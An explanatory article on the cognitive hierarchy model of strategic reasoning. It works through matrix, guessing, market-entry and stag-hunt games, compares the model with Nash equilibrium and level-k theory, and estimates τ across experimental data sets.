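# How well the cognitive hierarchy model explains departures from Nash equilibrium

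## Nash equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model

The cognitive hierarchy (CH) model is a theory of how people choose when the result depends on other people's choices as well as their own. It belongs to behavioural game theory, the branch of economics that compares mathematical models of strategic choice with what people do in experiments. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) proposed it in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* as an alternative to Nash equilibrium, the standard tool for predicting behaviour in such situations. In the model, people reason about one another in a limited number of steps, and each person believes everyone else has taken fewer. Economists have since applied it outside the laboratory, to firms entering markets and people playing lotteries.

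### Games, dominance and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. When two people choose at the same time from short lists, a table can show the whole game. The table below comes from an experiment in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta, 2000), and Camerer and colleagues later used the same game to illustrate their model. One player, Row, picks a row and the other, Column, picks a column. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

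| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 45, 66 | 82, 31 |
| **TM** | 22, 14 | 57, 55 |
| **BM** | 30, 42 | 28, 37 |
| **B** | 15, 60 | 61, 88 |

The players were students at the University of Arizona, and the experimenters excluded anyone who said they had studied game theory. Each student played 18 different games, with a new anonymous partner every time, and learned no results until all 18 were over. Each then drew one game at random and received 40 cents for every point earned in it. The CH model is a theory of one-shot games, which people play once and without feedback, so that they cannot learn.

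If Column picks L, T gives Row a payoff of 45, and her other strategies give 22, 30 and 15. If Column picks R, T gives 82, and the others give 57, 28 and 61. T is better whatever Column does, so Row can choose it without predicting Column's choice. One strategy dominates another if it gives a higher payoff against everything the other players might do, and the worse one is called a dominated strategy. A strategy weakly dominates another if it never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one.

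Column does need to form a belief about Row, because L is better for him against T and BM, and R is better against TM and B. His best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff given that belief. If he notices that T dominates Row's other strategies, and trusts her to notice it too, he expects T and picks L, which earns him 66 points instead of 31. Game theorists call this procedure of repeatedly deleting dominated strategies from the remaining game iterated dominance. Here it leaves one strategy for each player after two rounds.

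The surviving pair, T and L, is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's choice is best given what the others actually do. Both players would get more from B and R (61 for Row and 88 for Column), but Row could then get 82 by switching to T. Some other games have several equilibria, and in some the only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that players randomise over their strategies in exact proportions.

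### The two assumptions inside equilibrium

Camerer and colleagues split equilibrium into two assumptions. Rationality means that players choose well given their beliefs, and mutual consistency means that those beliefs are correct. The two are easy to confuse because a player who does badly can look irrational even if only his beliefs were wrong. Suppose Column believes that Row picks her row at random. He then expects an average of 45.5 points from L and 52.75 from R, so R is the rational choice. He ends up with 31 points because his belief was wrong.

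Players may have correct beliefs about what others will do because they have played many similar games. In a one-shot game, they lack that experience and would have to reach correct beliefs by reasoning alone. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2013) argue in their survey, *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, that in many games this reasoning is too complex to be a plausible description of how people think. Crawford (2008) points out in his lecture slides, *Minicourse on "Level-k Thinking"*, that even a player who can work out the equilibrium may doubt that the others can, or doubt that they expect it of one another.

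The CH model drops mutual consistency but keeps rationality for every player who reasons about others. Quantal response equilibrium, a rival theory, instead keeps beliefs correct and makes choices noisy. In many games, rationality alone rules nothing out, because every strategy can be justified by some belief. Camerer and colleagues therefore replaced correct beliefs with a specific theory of mistaken ones, which contains most of what is distinctive about the model.

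### The four parts of the model

Step-zero players don't reason about others. In the original model they choose uniformly at random, so each of m strategies has probability 1/m. Camerer and colleagues call this rule a placeholder, but it also helps with estimation. Researchers usually fit a model by finding the parameter value that makes the observed choices most probable, and if the model gives even one of those choices zero probability, the whole data set has zero probability. Random step-zero players prevent this by giving every strategy a positive probability.

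**The shares.** The fraction of players who take k steps of reasoning follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

The model's only free parameter, τ (tau), is the average number of steps players take. The model assumes that each extra step requires all the computations of the steps below it plus some more, so the ratio of step-k players to step-(k−1) players ought to shrink as k grows. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/k, the distribution is Poisson. At τ = 1.5, 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take four or more. Camerer and colleagues also tried letting the share of players at each step, up to seven, vary freely, but this barely improved the fit in four of the five data sets they examined.

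**The beliefs.** A step-k player thinks that everyone else takes fewer than k steps. Within that group, the player has the proportions right. The share of step-h players that a step-k player expects is

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)], for h below k,

and zero for h equal to k or above. At τ = 1.5 a step-2 player believes that 40% of the others are step-zero players and 60% are step-1 players, since 0.22 and 0.33 stand in that ratio.

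The model assumes that players think nobody else reasons as deeply as they do, yet know the exact relative numbers of those who reason less deeply. Camerer and colleagues defend the first assumption with psychological evidence that people overrate their relative skill. They also tried letting step-k players recognise others of their own kind, and that version fitted worse on five data sets. For the second assumption, they mainly point to a consequence, which is that beliefs become more accurate with more steps of thinking. At τ = 1.5, a step-1 player overlooks 78% of the population, a step-2 player 44% and a step-3 player 19%. Players who think many steps therefore hold nearly the same beliefs and make the same choices, so they have little to gain from thinking further.

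**Best response.** Every player above step zero picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff given these beliefs. If several strategies tie for the highest, the player chooses among them with equal probability.

With τ fixed, one can compute the model's prediction step by step, starting with step-0 players, then the best response to them, then the best response to the mixture of the two, and so on until the remaining shares are tiny. Finding an equilibrium instead requires solving for all strategies at once, because each must be a best response to the others. The step-by-step calculation also gives a single prediction when there are several equilibria. In the stag hunt, for example, each player chooses H or L. H yields 1 if everyone chooses H and 0 otherwise, while L yields a sure amount x between 0 and 1. Everyone choosing H is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing L. A step-1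 player expects each other player to choose H with probability ½. In a pair, H is therefore worth ½ to her, and she chooses it if x is below ½. In a group of three, H is worth only ¼, because both other players must choose it. Higher-step players make the same choice as she does. If x is 0.4, the model therefore predicts mostly H in pairs and mostly L in groups of three. In experiments, larger groups do end up in the poorer outcome more often.

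### The matrix game step by step

The Arizona game shows all four parts at work. At τ = 1.5 the calculation runs as follows.

| Steps | Share of players | Row's choice | Column's belief that Row picks T | Column's expected payoff from L | Column's expected payoff from R | Column's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | each row ¼ | none | – | – | L or R, ½ each |
| 1 | 33% | T | 25% | 45.5 | 52.75 | R |
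| 2 | 25% | T | 70% | 57.8 | 39.7 | L |
| 3 | 13% | T | 79% | 60.3 | 37.0 | L |
| 4 or more | 7% | T | above 79% | – | – | L |

Every Row player who reasons at all picks the dominant strategy, T, and a quarter of the step-zero players pick it by chance, so the model predicts that 83% of Row players choose T. Half the step-zero Column players and all the step-1 Column players pick R, for a predicted share of 45%. Column players need at least two steps of reasoning to work out that Row will probably choose T.

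Every Column player from that step up picks L. In general, once some step reaches a pure (non-random) equilibrium strategy, all higher steps play it too. The next player up faces the same mixture that already made L the best choice, plus some players who are playing the equilibrium, and L is also the best choice against them.

| | Row picks T | Column picks R |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 92% | 36% |
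| Nash equilibrium | 100% | 0% |
| CH model, τ = 1.5 | 83% | 45% |
| CH model, τ = 1.73 | 87% | 40% |

Camerer and colleagues picked this example because the CH model's advantage over equilibrium in it is the median for its data set. They write that they used the τ estimated for the whole data set, 1.73, but the predictions they print, 82% for T and 45% for R, match a τ near 1.5. At 1.73 the formulas give 87% and 40%, both closer to the data.

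All of the CH model's advantage over equilibrium at τ = 1.5 comes from Column. For Row, equilibrium misses by 8 percentage points and the CH model by 9, in opposite directions. For Column, equilibrium misses by 36 points and the CH model by 9. Choosing R was also costly for Column players. Against the rows people actually chose, L was worth about 66 points and R about 36, a difference of about $12 if the game was selected for payment.

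The model is less accurate about which mistakes Row players make. It spreads them evenly, about 6% on each of the dominated rows TM, BM and B, but every Row who strayed from T chose B. B contains the cell with the largest joint payoff, so some of them may have been hoping for a good result for both players, which the model doesn't allow for. The model's prediction of 45% for R also depends heavily on the step-zero rule. If step-1 Columns expected a step-zero Row to choose T 40% of the time instead of 25%, with the rest split evenly, they would choose L, and the prediction for R would drop to 11%.

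### Ancestors and the level-k model

The idea of counting steps of reasoning is older than the CH model. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked groups of 15 to 18 people to each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to p times the average won a prize. When p is below 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Nagel proposed instead that a player of degree 0 chooses 50 and a player of degree n chooses 50 times p to the power n. If p is 2/3, the choices are 50, 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 and so on. She found few players beyond the second step.

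In *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players*, Stahl and Wilson (1994) sorted people into types by their beliefs about their opponents. According to Crawford and colleagues, they could confidently classify 35 of their 40 subjects, of whom 18 best-responded to noisy step-1 players, 8 best-responded to random play, and 9 played the equilibrium with some noise. In *On Players' Models of Other Players* (1995), Stahl and Wilson ran a similar experiment and added a "worldly" type, who responds to an estimated mixture of step-1 and equilibrium players. They classified 17 subjects as worldly and only one as best-responding to noisy step-1 players. The worldly type anticipates the CH model in that it responds to a mixture of opponents, but Crawford and colleagues suspect that it fitted so well because its beliefs depended on parameters that Stahl and Wilson had estimated from the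 same data.

The level-k model, a close relative and competitor of the CH model, came from this work. A level-k player believes that all other players are exactly level k−1, while a CH player believes they are a mixture of all lower steps. The models agree at step 1, where players respond only to step 0, but their predictions can differ at higher steps. In Nagel's game with p = 2/3, a level-2 player expects an average of 33.3 and chooses 22.2. A step-2 player in the CH model with τ = 1.5 also expects some step-0 players, who choose 50 on average, so the expected average rises to 40 and the choice to 26.7. A level-3 player chooses 14.8, and a step-3 CH player chooses 23.9. In the Arizona game, both models assign the same choice to every step, so they can be distinguished only by the shares of players at each step.

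Camerer and colleagues object that level-k beliefs become less accurate as players reason through more steps. A level-5 player believes everyone else is level 4, though level-4 players are rare. One can reply that the level-k belief is easier to hold, and that what people actually believe is an empirical question. Crawford and colleagues wrote that no study had yet cleanly separated the choices predicted by level-k and the cognitive hierarchy model, though records of which payoffs people looked up in one experiment favoured level-k.

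In practice, researchers also handle mistakes differently in the level-k and CH models. In level-k work, they usually add errors to every level's choices, don't restrict the share of players at each level, and find few or no level-0 players. In the CH model, everyone else's mistakes have to be attributed to step-zero players, and the Poisson formula guarantees that some exist. Crawford notes that the Poisson restriction does little harm in some applications and a good deal in others.

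### What would count as success

In a game like the Arizona one, the CH model's prediction approaches equilibrium as τ grows without limit, because the step-zero and step-1 players vanish and everyone left chooses T or L. A researcher who chooses τ after seeing the data therefore can't do worse than equilibrium there, and will almost always do better. This isn't true of every game, but it is true of enough of them that a better fit is weak evidence by itself. Camerer and colleagues estimated τ at 2.18 from this game alone. At that value the model predicts 92% for T, which matches the data exactly, and 30% for R. Their estimate for the whole set of games was 1.73.

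To avoid adjusting τ to fit each game, Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed fixing it at 1.5 for any new one-shot game. This proposal can fail in several ways. τ might differ so much between games and populations that 1.5 is just an average of unlike values. The model might correct equilibrium's worst errors but worsen the predictions that equilibrium already gets right. A rival model with one parameter might do as well, or the step-zero rule might produce the result by itself, as it very nearly does for R. Each success should therefore be judged by whether it would have survived if someone had fixed τ and the step-zero rule before seeing the data.

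## Guessing games and market entry games: departures and near-agreement

In Nagel's guessing game, each player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. The Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0, but first-time groups usually average between 20 and 35. In a market entry game, people decide separately whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. In equilibrium, the number of entrants matches the market's capacity, and experimental groups come close to this on their first try. Camerer and colleagues rely heavily on these two games to support the cognitive hierarchy model, because the same calculation predicts the large departure from equilibrium in the first and the near-agreement in the second.

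### The guessing game at τ = 1.5

The table extends the step-by-step calculation to the whole population. It leaves out the effect of a player's own number on the average, which is tiny in a large group.

| Steps | Share of players | Average they expect | Number they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | none | anything from 0 to 100 |
| 1 | 33% | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 40 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 35.9 | 23.9 |
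| 4 | 5% | 34.3 | 22.8 |
| 5 or more | 2% | just under 34 | about 22.4 |

The whole population then averages 33.5, and the winning number is 22.3. The choices level off near 22 because more than a fifth of the players choose at random, which keeps the average high enough to make 0 a bad guess.

The model also predicts that players who reason at least one step never choose a number below the winning one. Each of them ignores everyone who reasons as many steps as she does or more, and those people choose numbers no higher than hers, so she always expects too high an average. Only step-zero players choose numbers below the winning one, by chance, and at τ = 1.5 these make up about 5% of all choices.

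### Twenty-four groups of players

Camerer and colleagues collected 24 sets of guessing data and, for each, chose the τ whose predicted average came closest to the actual average. The estimates run from 0 to 4.9. Recomputing from their table gives a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30, but the paper's introduction and the bottom line of the table swap these two figures. Six of the groups illustrate the range. Spread is the standard deviation of the choices.

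| Group | People | Average choice | Fitted τ | Spread, actual | Spread, CH model | Most common choice, actual | Most common choice, CH model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 33 | 34 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 | 17.5 | 19.4 | 27 | 34 |
| US high school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 16.3 | 33 | 34 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 | 16.1 | 11.4 | 22 | 26 |
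| Newspaper readers | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 | 20.2 | 10.6 | 1 | 24 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 | 21.8 | 9.2 | 0 | 16 |

The model reproduces the average choices almost perfectly because τ was fitted to them, so the match is not evidence for the model. The spread of choices is a fairer test because it was not used to choose τ. Across all 24 groups, the correlation between predicted and actual spread is 0.72. The predictions are good for the first three groups in the table. For newspaper readers and game theorists, the actual spread is at least about twice the predicted spread, and the most common choice is at or next to the equilibrium. To produce an average of 19 or 23, the model must assume that nearly everyone reasons several steps, which bunches the choices in the teens and twenties. In the real groups, these averages came from a mix of choices at 0 and choices far above it.

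With τ fixed at 1.5 in advance, the CH model would have predicted an average guess of 33.5 for all six groups. That is off by 1 point for the high school students, 4 for the chief executives and 14 for the game theorists. The equilibrium prediction is off by between 19 and 38 points, so the CH model is closer for every group, but equilibrium is easy to beat here. Assuming that people guess 33, or two thirds of 50, would have predicted the averages about as well as the CH model.

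Changing the multiplier is a harder test, because the model's prediction must then change by the right amount. The next table compares average first-round choices with the predictions of the CH formulas, with τ fixed at 1.5. The results for multipliers of one half, two thirds and four thirds come from Nagel, and the other four come from groups of seven in an experiment by Ho, Camerer and Weigelt.

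| Multiplier | Allowed numbers | Equilibrium | Average choice | CH model, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0–100 | 0 | 27.1 | 26.7 |
| 2/3 | 0–100 | 0 | 36.7 | 33.5 |
| 0.7 | 0–100 | 0 | 38.9 | 35.0 |
| 0.9 | 0–100 | 0 | 49.4 | 44.6 |
| 1.1 | 100–200 | 200 | 152.1 | 167 |
| 1.3 | 100–200 | 200 | 150.0 | 187 |
| 4/3 | 0–100 | 0 or 100 | 60.1 | 71 |

The model's errors are 5 points or less for multipliers up to 0.9. It predicts poorly above 1, and worst at 1.3, where one step of reasoning leads to 195 but the group's average was exactly the midpoint of the range. The fitted τ for that group is 0, which implies that no one reasoned about the other players. Camerer and colleagues suggest that people have trouble seeing that they should choose very large numbers when the multiplier exceeds 1. They learn this quickly, though. In Nagel's sessions with a multiplier of 4/3, 59% of players chose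 100, the maximum, by the third round.

Two other sets of games in the collection have their equilibrium inside the range of possible guesses. In one, with an equilibrium of 72, the fitted τ runs from 2.0 to 4.9, though the highest value comes from only 14 people. In the other, the equilibrium is 42 and guesses clustered around 48, with a spread of 7.7. The model matches their average only at τ = 0.2, where it predicts a spread of 26.4.

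### Where the numbers cluster

Individual choices test the model more sharply than averages do. At τ = 1.5, the model predicts that a quarter of players, the step-2 players, will choose about 27. In Nagel's two-thirds sessions, almost half the choices were near 33 or near 22, and few were between 26 and 29. Lowering τ to 1.1, the value that fits her average, only moves the step-2 choice to 27.5. The level-k model predicts the two clusters, at 50 × 2/3 and 50 × 2/3 × 2/3.

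*One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) reports the same pattern on a much larger scale. It analyses contests in the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, which drew about 7,900 entries in all. The prizes included two club-class tickets across the Atlantic, and readers had a week or two to think. The averages were 18.9, 25.5 and 22.1. In all three contests the most popular numbers were 33, 22 and the equilibrium.

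The clusters can be located by fitting a mixture of four bell curves and an even spread over the whole range. With one curve fixed near 0, the centres of the other three came out at 33.5, 22.9 and 13.5, close to the level-k predictions of 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. With τ = 3, the value that matches the readers' average, the CH model puts steps 1 to 4 at 33, 25, 21 and 18. The estimated shares also fit the CH model poorly. About 27% of readers were scattered over the range, 11% were near 33, 23% near 22, 12% near 14 and 27% near 0. The model's Poisson distribution has a single peak, so it cannot reproduce the fall to 12% followed by the rise to 27%.

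The cluster at the equilibrium also conflicts with the assumption that everyone underestimates everyone else. Nagel and colleagues drew 50 comments at random from those in which *Spektrum* readers described the full chain of reasoning down to 0. Of these 50 readers, 21 chose a number between 0 and 1, and most of the other 29 stayed below 10. The 50 averaged 6, while the winning number was 14.7, so they overestimated how far others would reason. A mathematics class of 13- and 14-year-olds in Göttingen entered 0.0228623 after one pupil argued that the magazine's readers must be quite sophisticated. The readers who judged the crowd best had first tried the game on friends, relatives or pupils. Half of these 21 readers chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants.

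Clusters at 33 and 22 are not enough to show how people reasoned. Someone could also reach 22 by first ruling out every number above 66.7, because two thirds of the average can never exceed it, then assuming that the others choose at random from what remains. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, designed an experiment to distinguish between such ways of reasoning. Each of 88 subjects played 16 different games without feedback. In each game, each player had her own range and multiplier, and earned more the closer her number came to her multiplier times her partner's number.

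Suppose a player may choose from 100 to 500 and aims for 0.7 times her partner's choice, while her partner may choose from 300 to 900 and aims for 1.3 times hers. A level-1 player expects her partner to choose 600, the middle of his range, so she chooses 420. A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner, who would choose 1.3 × 300 = 390, so she chooses 273. The equilibrium choice is 210. Over 16 such games, each rule produces a distinct sequence of choices that is almost impossible to match by accident, since each game allowed between 200 and 800 whole numbers.

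Of the 88 subjects, 43 chose exactly the number prescribed by a single rule in at least 7 of the 16 games. Twenty matched level 1, 12 level 2, 3 level 3 and 8 the equilibrium. Nobody matched the rule that starts by eliminating dominated numbers. Costa-Gomes and Crawford conclude that the 35 level-k subjects understood the games and departed from equilibrium because of their beliefs about their partners. The other 45 subjects are harder to classify, and 14 of them chose dominated numbers in at least a fifth of the games.

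The 12 level-2 subjects are less of a problem for the CH model than the clusters in Nagel's data. Against a single partner, if each extra unit of error lowers her payoff by the same amount, a player does best to aim at the median of what she expects. A step-2 player at τ = 1.5 thinks there is a 60% chance that her partner is a step-1 player, so the median is the step-1 number, and she chooses exactly what a level-2 player would. In a large group the target depends on the average instead, so the two models predict different choices, and the evidence favours level-k.

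### Two players, then one

In the two-player guessing game, the average lies halfway between the two numbers, so two thirds of it is always closer to the lower one. Zero therefore wins or ties against any number, so it is the best choice whatever a player expects her opponent to do. In the CH model, every player who takes at least one step of reasoning should choose zero, which at τ = 1.5 means 78% of people.

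In *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior*, Grosskopf and Nagel (2007) had 132 first-year students in Barcelona play the two-person guessing game. Thirteen of them (10%) chose 0 in the first round, and 28 chose a number above 50. The model can produce so few zeros only if τ is about 0.1. Data from Camerer and colleagues show the same shortfall in a smaller sample. Twenty-four Caltech students playing in pairs averaged 21.7, for a fitted τ of 0.8, and 24 students from a nearby community college averaged 54.2, for a fitted τ of 0.

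A person who says 30 in a group of 15 may have worked out that 0 is the equilibrium but doubt that the others will choose it. In a pair, such doubt is no reason to avoid 0, yet the students still did not choose it. Their first choices hardly differed from those of students who started with the many-player game. Repetition helped mainly when players saw their partner's number. After ten rounds with the same partner, 74% of those players chose 0, compared with 26% of those who learned only whether they had won and 25% of those who learned nothing. Students who moved from the many-player game to the two-player game raised their numbers, which makes no sense for anyone who understands either game. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that most players don't look for dominant strategies, and that this is also the main reason people choose positive numbers in large groups.

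*The one player guessing game* (Bosch-Rosa and Meissner, 2020) reports a later experiment in which 80 people in Berlin each chose two numbers and earned more the closer each number came to two thirds of the average of the two. With no other player, there is nobody to have beliefs about, and the best answer is 0 for both numbers. Only 25 people, or 31%, found it. All 80 then played against a real partner, with payoffs that depended on distance in the same way, so the best reply was half the partner's number. Of the 25 who had solved the first task, 24 chose 0.

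Bosch-Rosa and Meissner regard this as inconsistent with level-k models, which assume that everybody understands the game and makes mistakes only about other people. The objection also applies to every CH player above step zero. Participants' stated beliefs also support this objection. Those who had solved the one-player task forecast the others' choices more accurately and chose numbers closer to the best reply to their stated beliefs. They still earned no more than the rest, because they chose 0 when the best number against that group was about 9.

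Requiring exactly 0 and 0 is a strict standard, and some people who missed it chose two small numbers close together, which suggests that they understood part of the problem. Participants also learned from the one-player task: half of them chose 0 against a partner afterwards, compared with 29% of a separate group who had never seen it. Still, it is hard to infer a person's number of reasoning steps from a single guess when so many people have trouble with the game's arithmetic. The exact matches that Costa-Gomes and Crawford found show that some people do reason in steps about others. Everyone else's guesses reflect a mix of such reasoning and confusion, and both affect the estimate of τ.

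### The entry game

In a market entry game, the market has room for a share d of the people who could enter. If that share or fewer enter, each entrant earns 1. If more enter, entrants earn nothing. Anyone who stays out earns 0.5. With many players, one person's decision doesn't change the total, so a player should enter if she expects the share of entrants to be below d and stay out if she expects it to be above. In equilibrium, the share who enter equals d.

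Step-zero players enter half the time, whatever the size of the market. Step-1 players expect half of the others to enter, so they enter when d is above 50% and stay out when it is below. Step-2 players at τ = 1.5 believe that 40% of the others are step-zero players and 60% are step-1 players. When d is below 50%, they expect half of the step-zero players and none of the step-1 players to enter, or 20% in all, so they enter if d is above 20%. When d is above 50%, they expect 80% to enter, so they enter only if d is above 80%.

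Step-3 players look for whatever room the first three groups have left, and each higher step does the same with the groups below it. The table shows this calculation for five market sizes, the same ones Camerer and colleagues used in their experiment, where groups of 12 students faced markets with room for 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of them.

| Steps | Share of players | d = 17% | d = 33% | d = 50% | d = 67% | d = 83% |
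|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | half enter | half enter | half enter | half enter | half enter |
| 1 | 33% | out | out | half enter | in | in |
| 2 | 25% | out | in | half enter | out | in |
| 3 | 13% | in | out | half enter | in | out |
| 4 or more | 7% | out | out | half enter | in | in |
| **Total entering, CH model** | | **24%** | **36%** | **50%** | **64%** | **76%** |
| **Total entering, equilibrium** | | **17%** | **33%** | **50%** | **67%** | **83%** |

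Total entry rises with the size of the market, even though entry by players at any one step does not rise smoothly. Daniel Kahneman, who saw entry track market size in his own pilot experiments, wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic." In the cognitive hierarchy model, players at each higher step enter where lower-step players have left room and stay out where they have overcrowded the market. Higher-step players behave as though they moved later and could see who had already entered, although everyone decides at once.

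In experiments, too many people enter small markets and too few enter large ones, and the model reproduces this pattern. Camerer and colleagues attribute it to step-zero players, who supply 11% entry even in a market with no room. The table shows a second cause. In the market with room for 17%, step-3 players expect only 14% to enter, so they all enter. None of them accounts for the others at the same step, so total entry exceeds capacity. The same happens with step-2 players in the market with room for 33%.

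The mixed beliefs of the CH model matter more here than in the guessing game. With level-k beliefs, step-2 players would expect no one to enter small markets, those with room for less than half the players, and everyone to enter larger ones. They would therefore always do the opposite of step-1 players, step-3 players would do the opposite of step-2 players, and so on. With the same shares of players at each step, 41% would enter any small market and 59% any larger one. In experiments, entry rises steadily with market size, so CH beliefs fit this game better than level-k beliefs, whereas the clusters at 33 and 22 in the guessing game favor level-k beliefs.

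The choice of τ hardly affects the predictions at these market sizes. Fitting the entry data alone gives an estimate of 0.73, half the recommended value, but with that value the large-market formulas predict 24%, 37%, 50%, 63% and 76%. The model's success in the entry game is therefore robust to the choice of τ, but it is little evidence of how many steps of reasoning people take.

### When entry rises with demand

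The model does not guarantee that larger markets attract more entrants. The trouble spot is the middle. Just below one half, all step-1 players stay out, and higher-step players see room and want to enter. Just above one half, all step-1 players enter and the higher steps want to stay out. If everyone above step 1 acts on this, entry is

½f(0) + f(2) + f(3) + … just below one half, and

½f(0) + f(1) just above it.

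Entry does not drop at the crossing as long as the step-1 players are at least as numerous as everyone above them:

f(1) ≥ f(2) + f(3) + … = 1 − f(0) − f(1).

Moving the terms to one side gives f(0) + 2f(1) ≥ 1. Under the Poisson formula f(0) is e^(−τ) and f(1) is τe^(−τ), so the condition becomes

1 + 2τ ≥ e^τ,

which holds for τ up to about 1.25. At τ = 1.5 the left side is 4 and the right side is 4.48, so the value that Camerer and colleagues recommend for new games breaks the condition.

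At τ = 1.5, the model predicts a small drop in entry as market capacity rises past one half, but only within about a quarter of a percentage point of one half. Just below one half, entry by step-2 and step-3 players pushes the expected total above one half, so step-4 players stay out. Following the rule through all the steps gives 50.2% entry just below one half and 49.8% just above. Camerer and colleagues propose testing for the dip with at least 100 players and capacities of 49% and 51%. At τ = 1.5, their own formulas give 48.9% and 51.1% entry at those capacities, so the experiment would not find the dip.

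### Matching others and avoiding them

The two games come out so differently because players respond to mistaken beliefs in opposite ways. In the guessing game, a player who expects high numbers chooses a fairly high number herself, so her error moves the average in the same direction as the errors she is responding to. In the entry game, a player who expects a crowd stays out, which corrects the crowding. Economists call choices strategic complements when each player wants to move in the same direction as the others, and strategic substitutes when each wants to move in the opposite direction.

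Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran varied only this feature in an experiment that Camerer and colleagues reanalyse. Groups of four chose prices from 1 to 30. In one version a player earned more by matching the others' prices, and in the other by pricing high when the others priced low. In both versions, the equilibrium price was 11 for players with one cost structure and 14 for players with the other.

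| | Equilibrium | Median price chosen | CH model, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, first cost type | 11 | 21 | 21 |
| Matching pays, second cost type | 14 | 22.5 | 26 |
| Opposing pays, first cost type | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Opposing pays, second cost type | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The agreement is striking, but it depends partly on adjustments that Camerer and colleagues made after seeing the results. Players saw their payoffs in nominal terms and had to divide by the others' average price to find their real earnings. The model fits only if players at every step skip that division. Camerer and colleagues also had to assume that step-1 players act as if a single random draw set the prices of all three other players. The best-fitting values of τ are far apart, at 0.6 when players gain by matching the others' prices and 2.6 when they gain by moving in the opposite direction. The CH model correctly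 predicts the direction of the difference between the two games and, with a single τ, much of its size.

### Larger groups in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, H pays 1 only if everyone chooses it, and L pays a sure amount x. In a group of n, H is worth (½)^(n−1) to a step-1 player, so she chooses it only if x is below that threshold. The threshold is ½ in a pair, ⅛ in a group of four and 1/64 in a group of seven. Higher-step players make the same choice as step-1 players, so at τ = 1.5 the model predicts that 89% of players choose H when x is below the threshold and 89% choose L when it is above. In a pair, this agrees with risk dominance, an older principle for selecting among equilibria, which favours the choice that does better against an opponent equally likely to choose either.

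Because the threshold falls, the model correctly predicts that larger groups coordinate worse. The parameter τ only sets the number of step-zero players, who can stray from the majority, and does not affect the threshold. The effect of group size comes entirely from the assumption that other players' random choices are independent.

Camerer and colleagues dropped that assumption in the pricing games. They report that dropping it also improves the fit in guessing games and in weak-link games, which are close relatives of the stag hunt in which the lowest choice in the group decides the result. If a step-1 player in the stag hunt expects the others either all to choose H or all not to, with equal probability, H is worth ½ to her in a group of any size, and the model no longer predicts that larger groups do worse.

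## Measuring the fit against Nash equilibrium

A few well-known games are a narrow basis for judging a general theory, so Camerer and colleagues also fitted the CH model to 60 games from five sources and compared its performance on each source with that of Nash equilibrium. The CH model fits better on all five, but the size of its advantage depends a good deal on the measure of fit.

### Estimating τ

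They estimated τ by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed choices most probable. The likelihood at a given τ is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to all the choices people made. That product is a tiny number, so researchers work with its logarithm:

ln L(τ) = Σ n_s ln P_s(τ)

Here n_s is the number of people who chose strategy s, and P_s(τ) is the probability the model gives to s. The log-likelihood can't be above zero, and values closer to zero mean a better fit. If one model's log-likelihood is one point higher than another's, the data are about 2.7 times as probable under that model.

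For the Arizona matrix game, with 100 players in each role, the observed shares give the sum

92 ln P(T) + 8 ln P(B) + 64 ln P(L) + 36 ln P(R).

| τ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −208 | −122 | −107 | −102 | −114 |

At τ = 0 everyone picks at random. Raising τ makes T and L more probable, which improves the score until R, which 36 people chose, becomes too improbable. The score peaks at a τ of about 2, but any τ between 1.5 and 2.5 comes within 5 points of the peak, so a single game doesn't let us estimate τ very precisely. The published estimate of 2.18 has a 95% confidence interval from 1.48 to 2.67.

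### The five data sets

Thirty-three of the 60 games are matrix games like the Arizona one. Twelve come from Stahl and Wilson, eight from an experiment by David Cooper and John Van Huyck, and 13 from the Arizona experiment itself. Another 22 are games with mixed equilibria, which Camerer and colleagues took from earlier publications, rescaling the payoffs so that players won or lost about a dollar in each. The other five are the entry games for groups of 12. Forty-eight students, half from Caltech and half from Pasadena City College, played both the mixed games and the entry games, without seeing any results along the way.

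The table gives both scores that Camerer and colleagues used. Mean squared deviation is the squared gap between each strategy's predicted and observed shares, averaged over strategies. Each data set has one τ for all its games.

| Data set | τ | Log-likelihood, CH | Log-likelihood, equilibrium | Mean squared deviation, CH | Mean squared deviation, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl–Wilson | 1.54 | −458 | −1,823 | 0.0327 | 0.0882 |
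| Cooper–Van Huyck | 0.82 | −868 | −5,422 | 0.0145 | 0.2038 |
| Arizona | 1.73 | −274 | −1,819 | 0.0097 | 0.1367 |
| Mixed | 1.48 | −872 | −1,270 | 0.0179 | 0.0387 |
| Entry | 0.73 | −150 | −154 | 0.0005 | 0.0049 |

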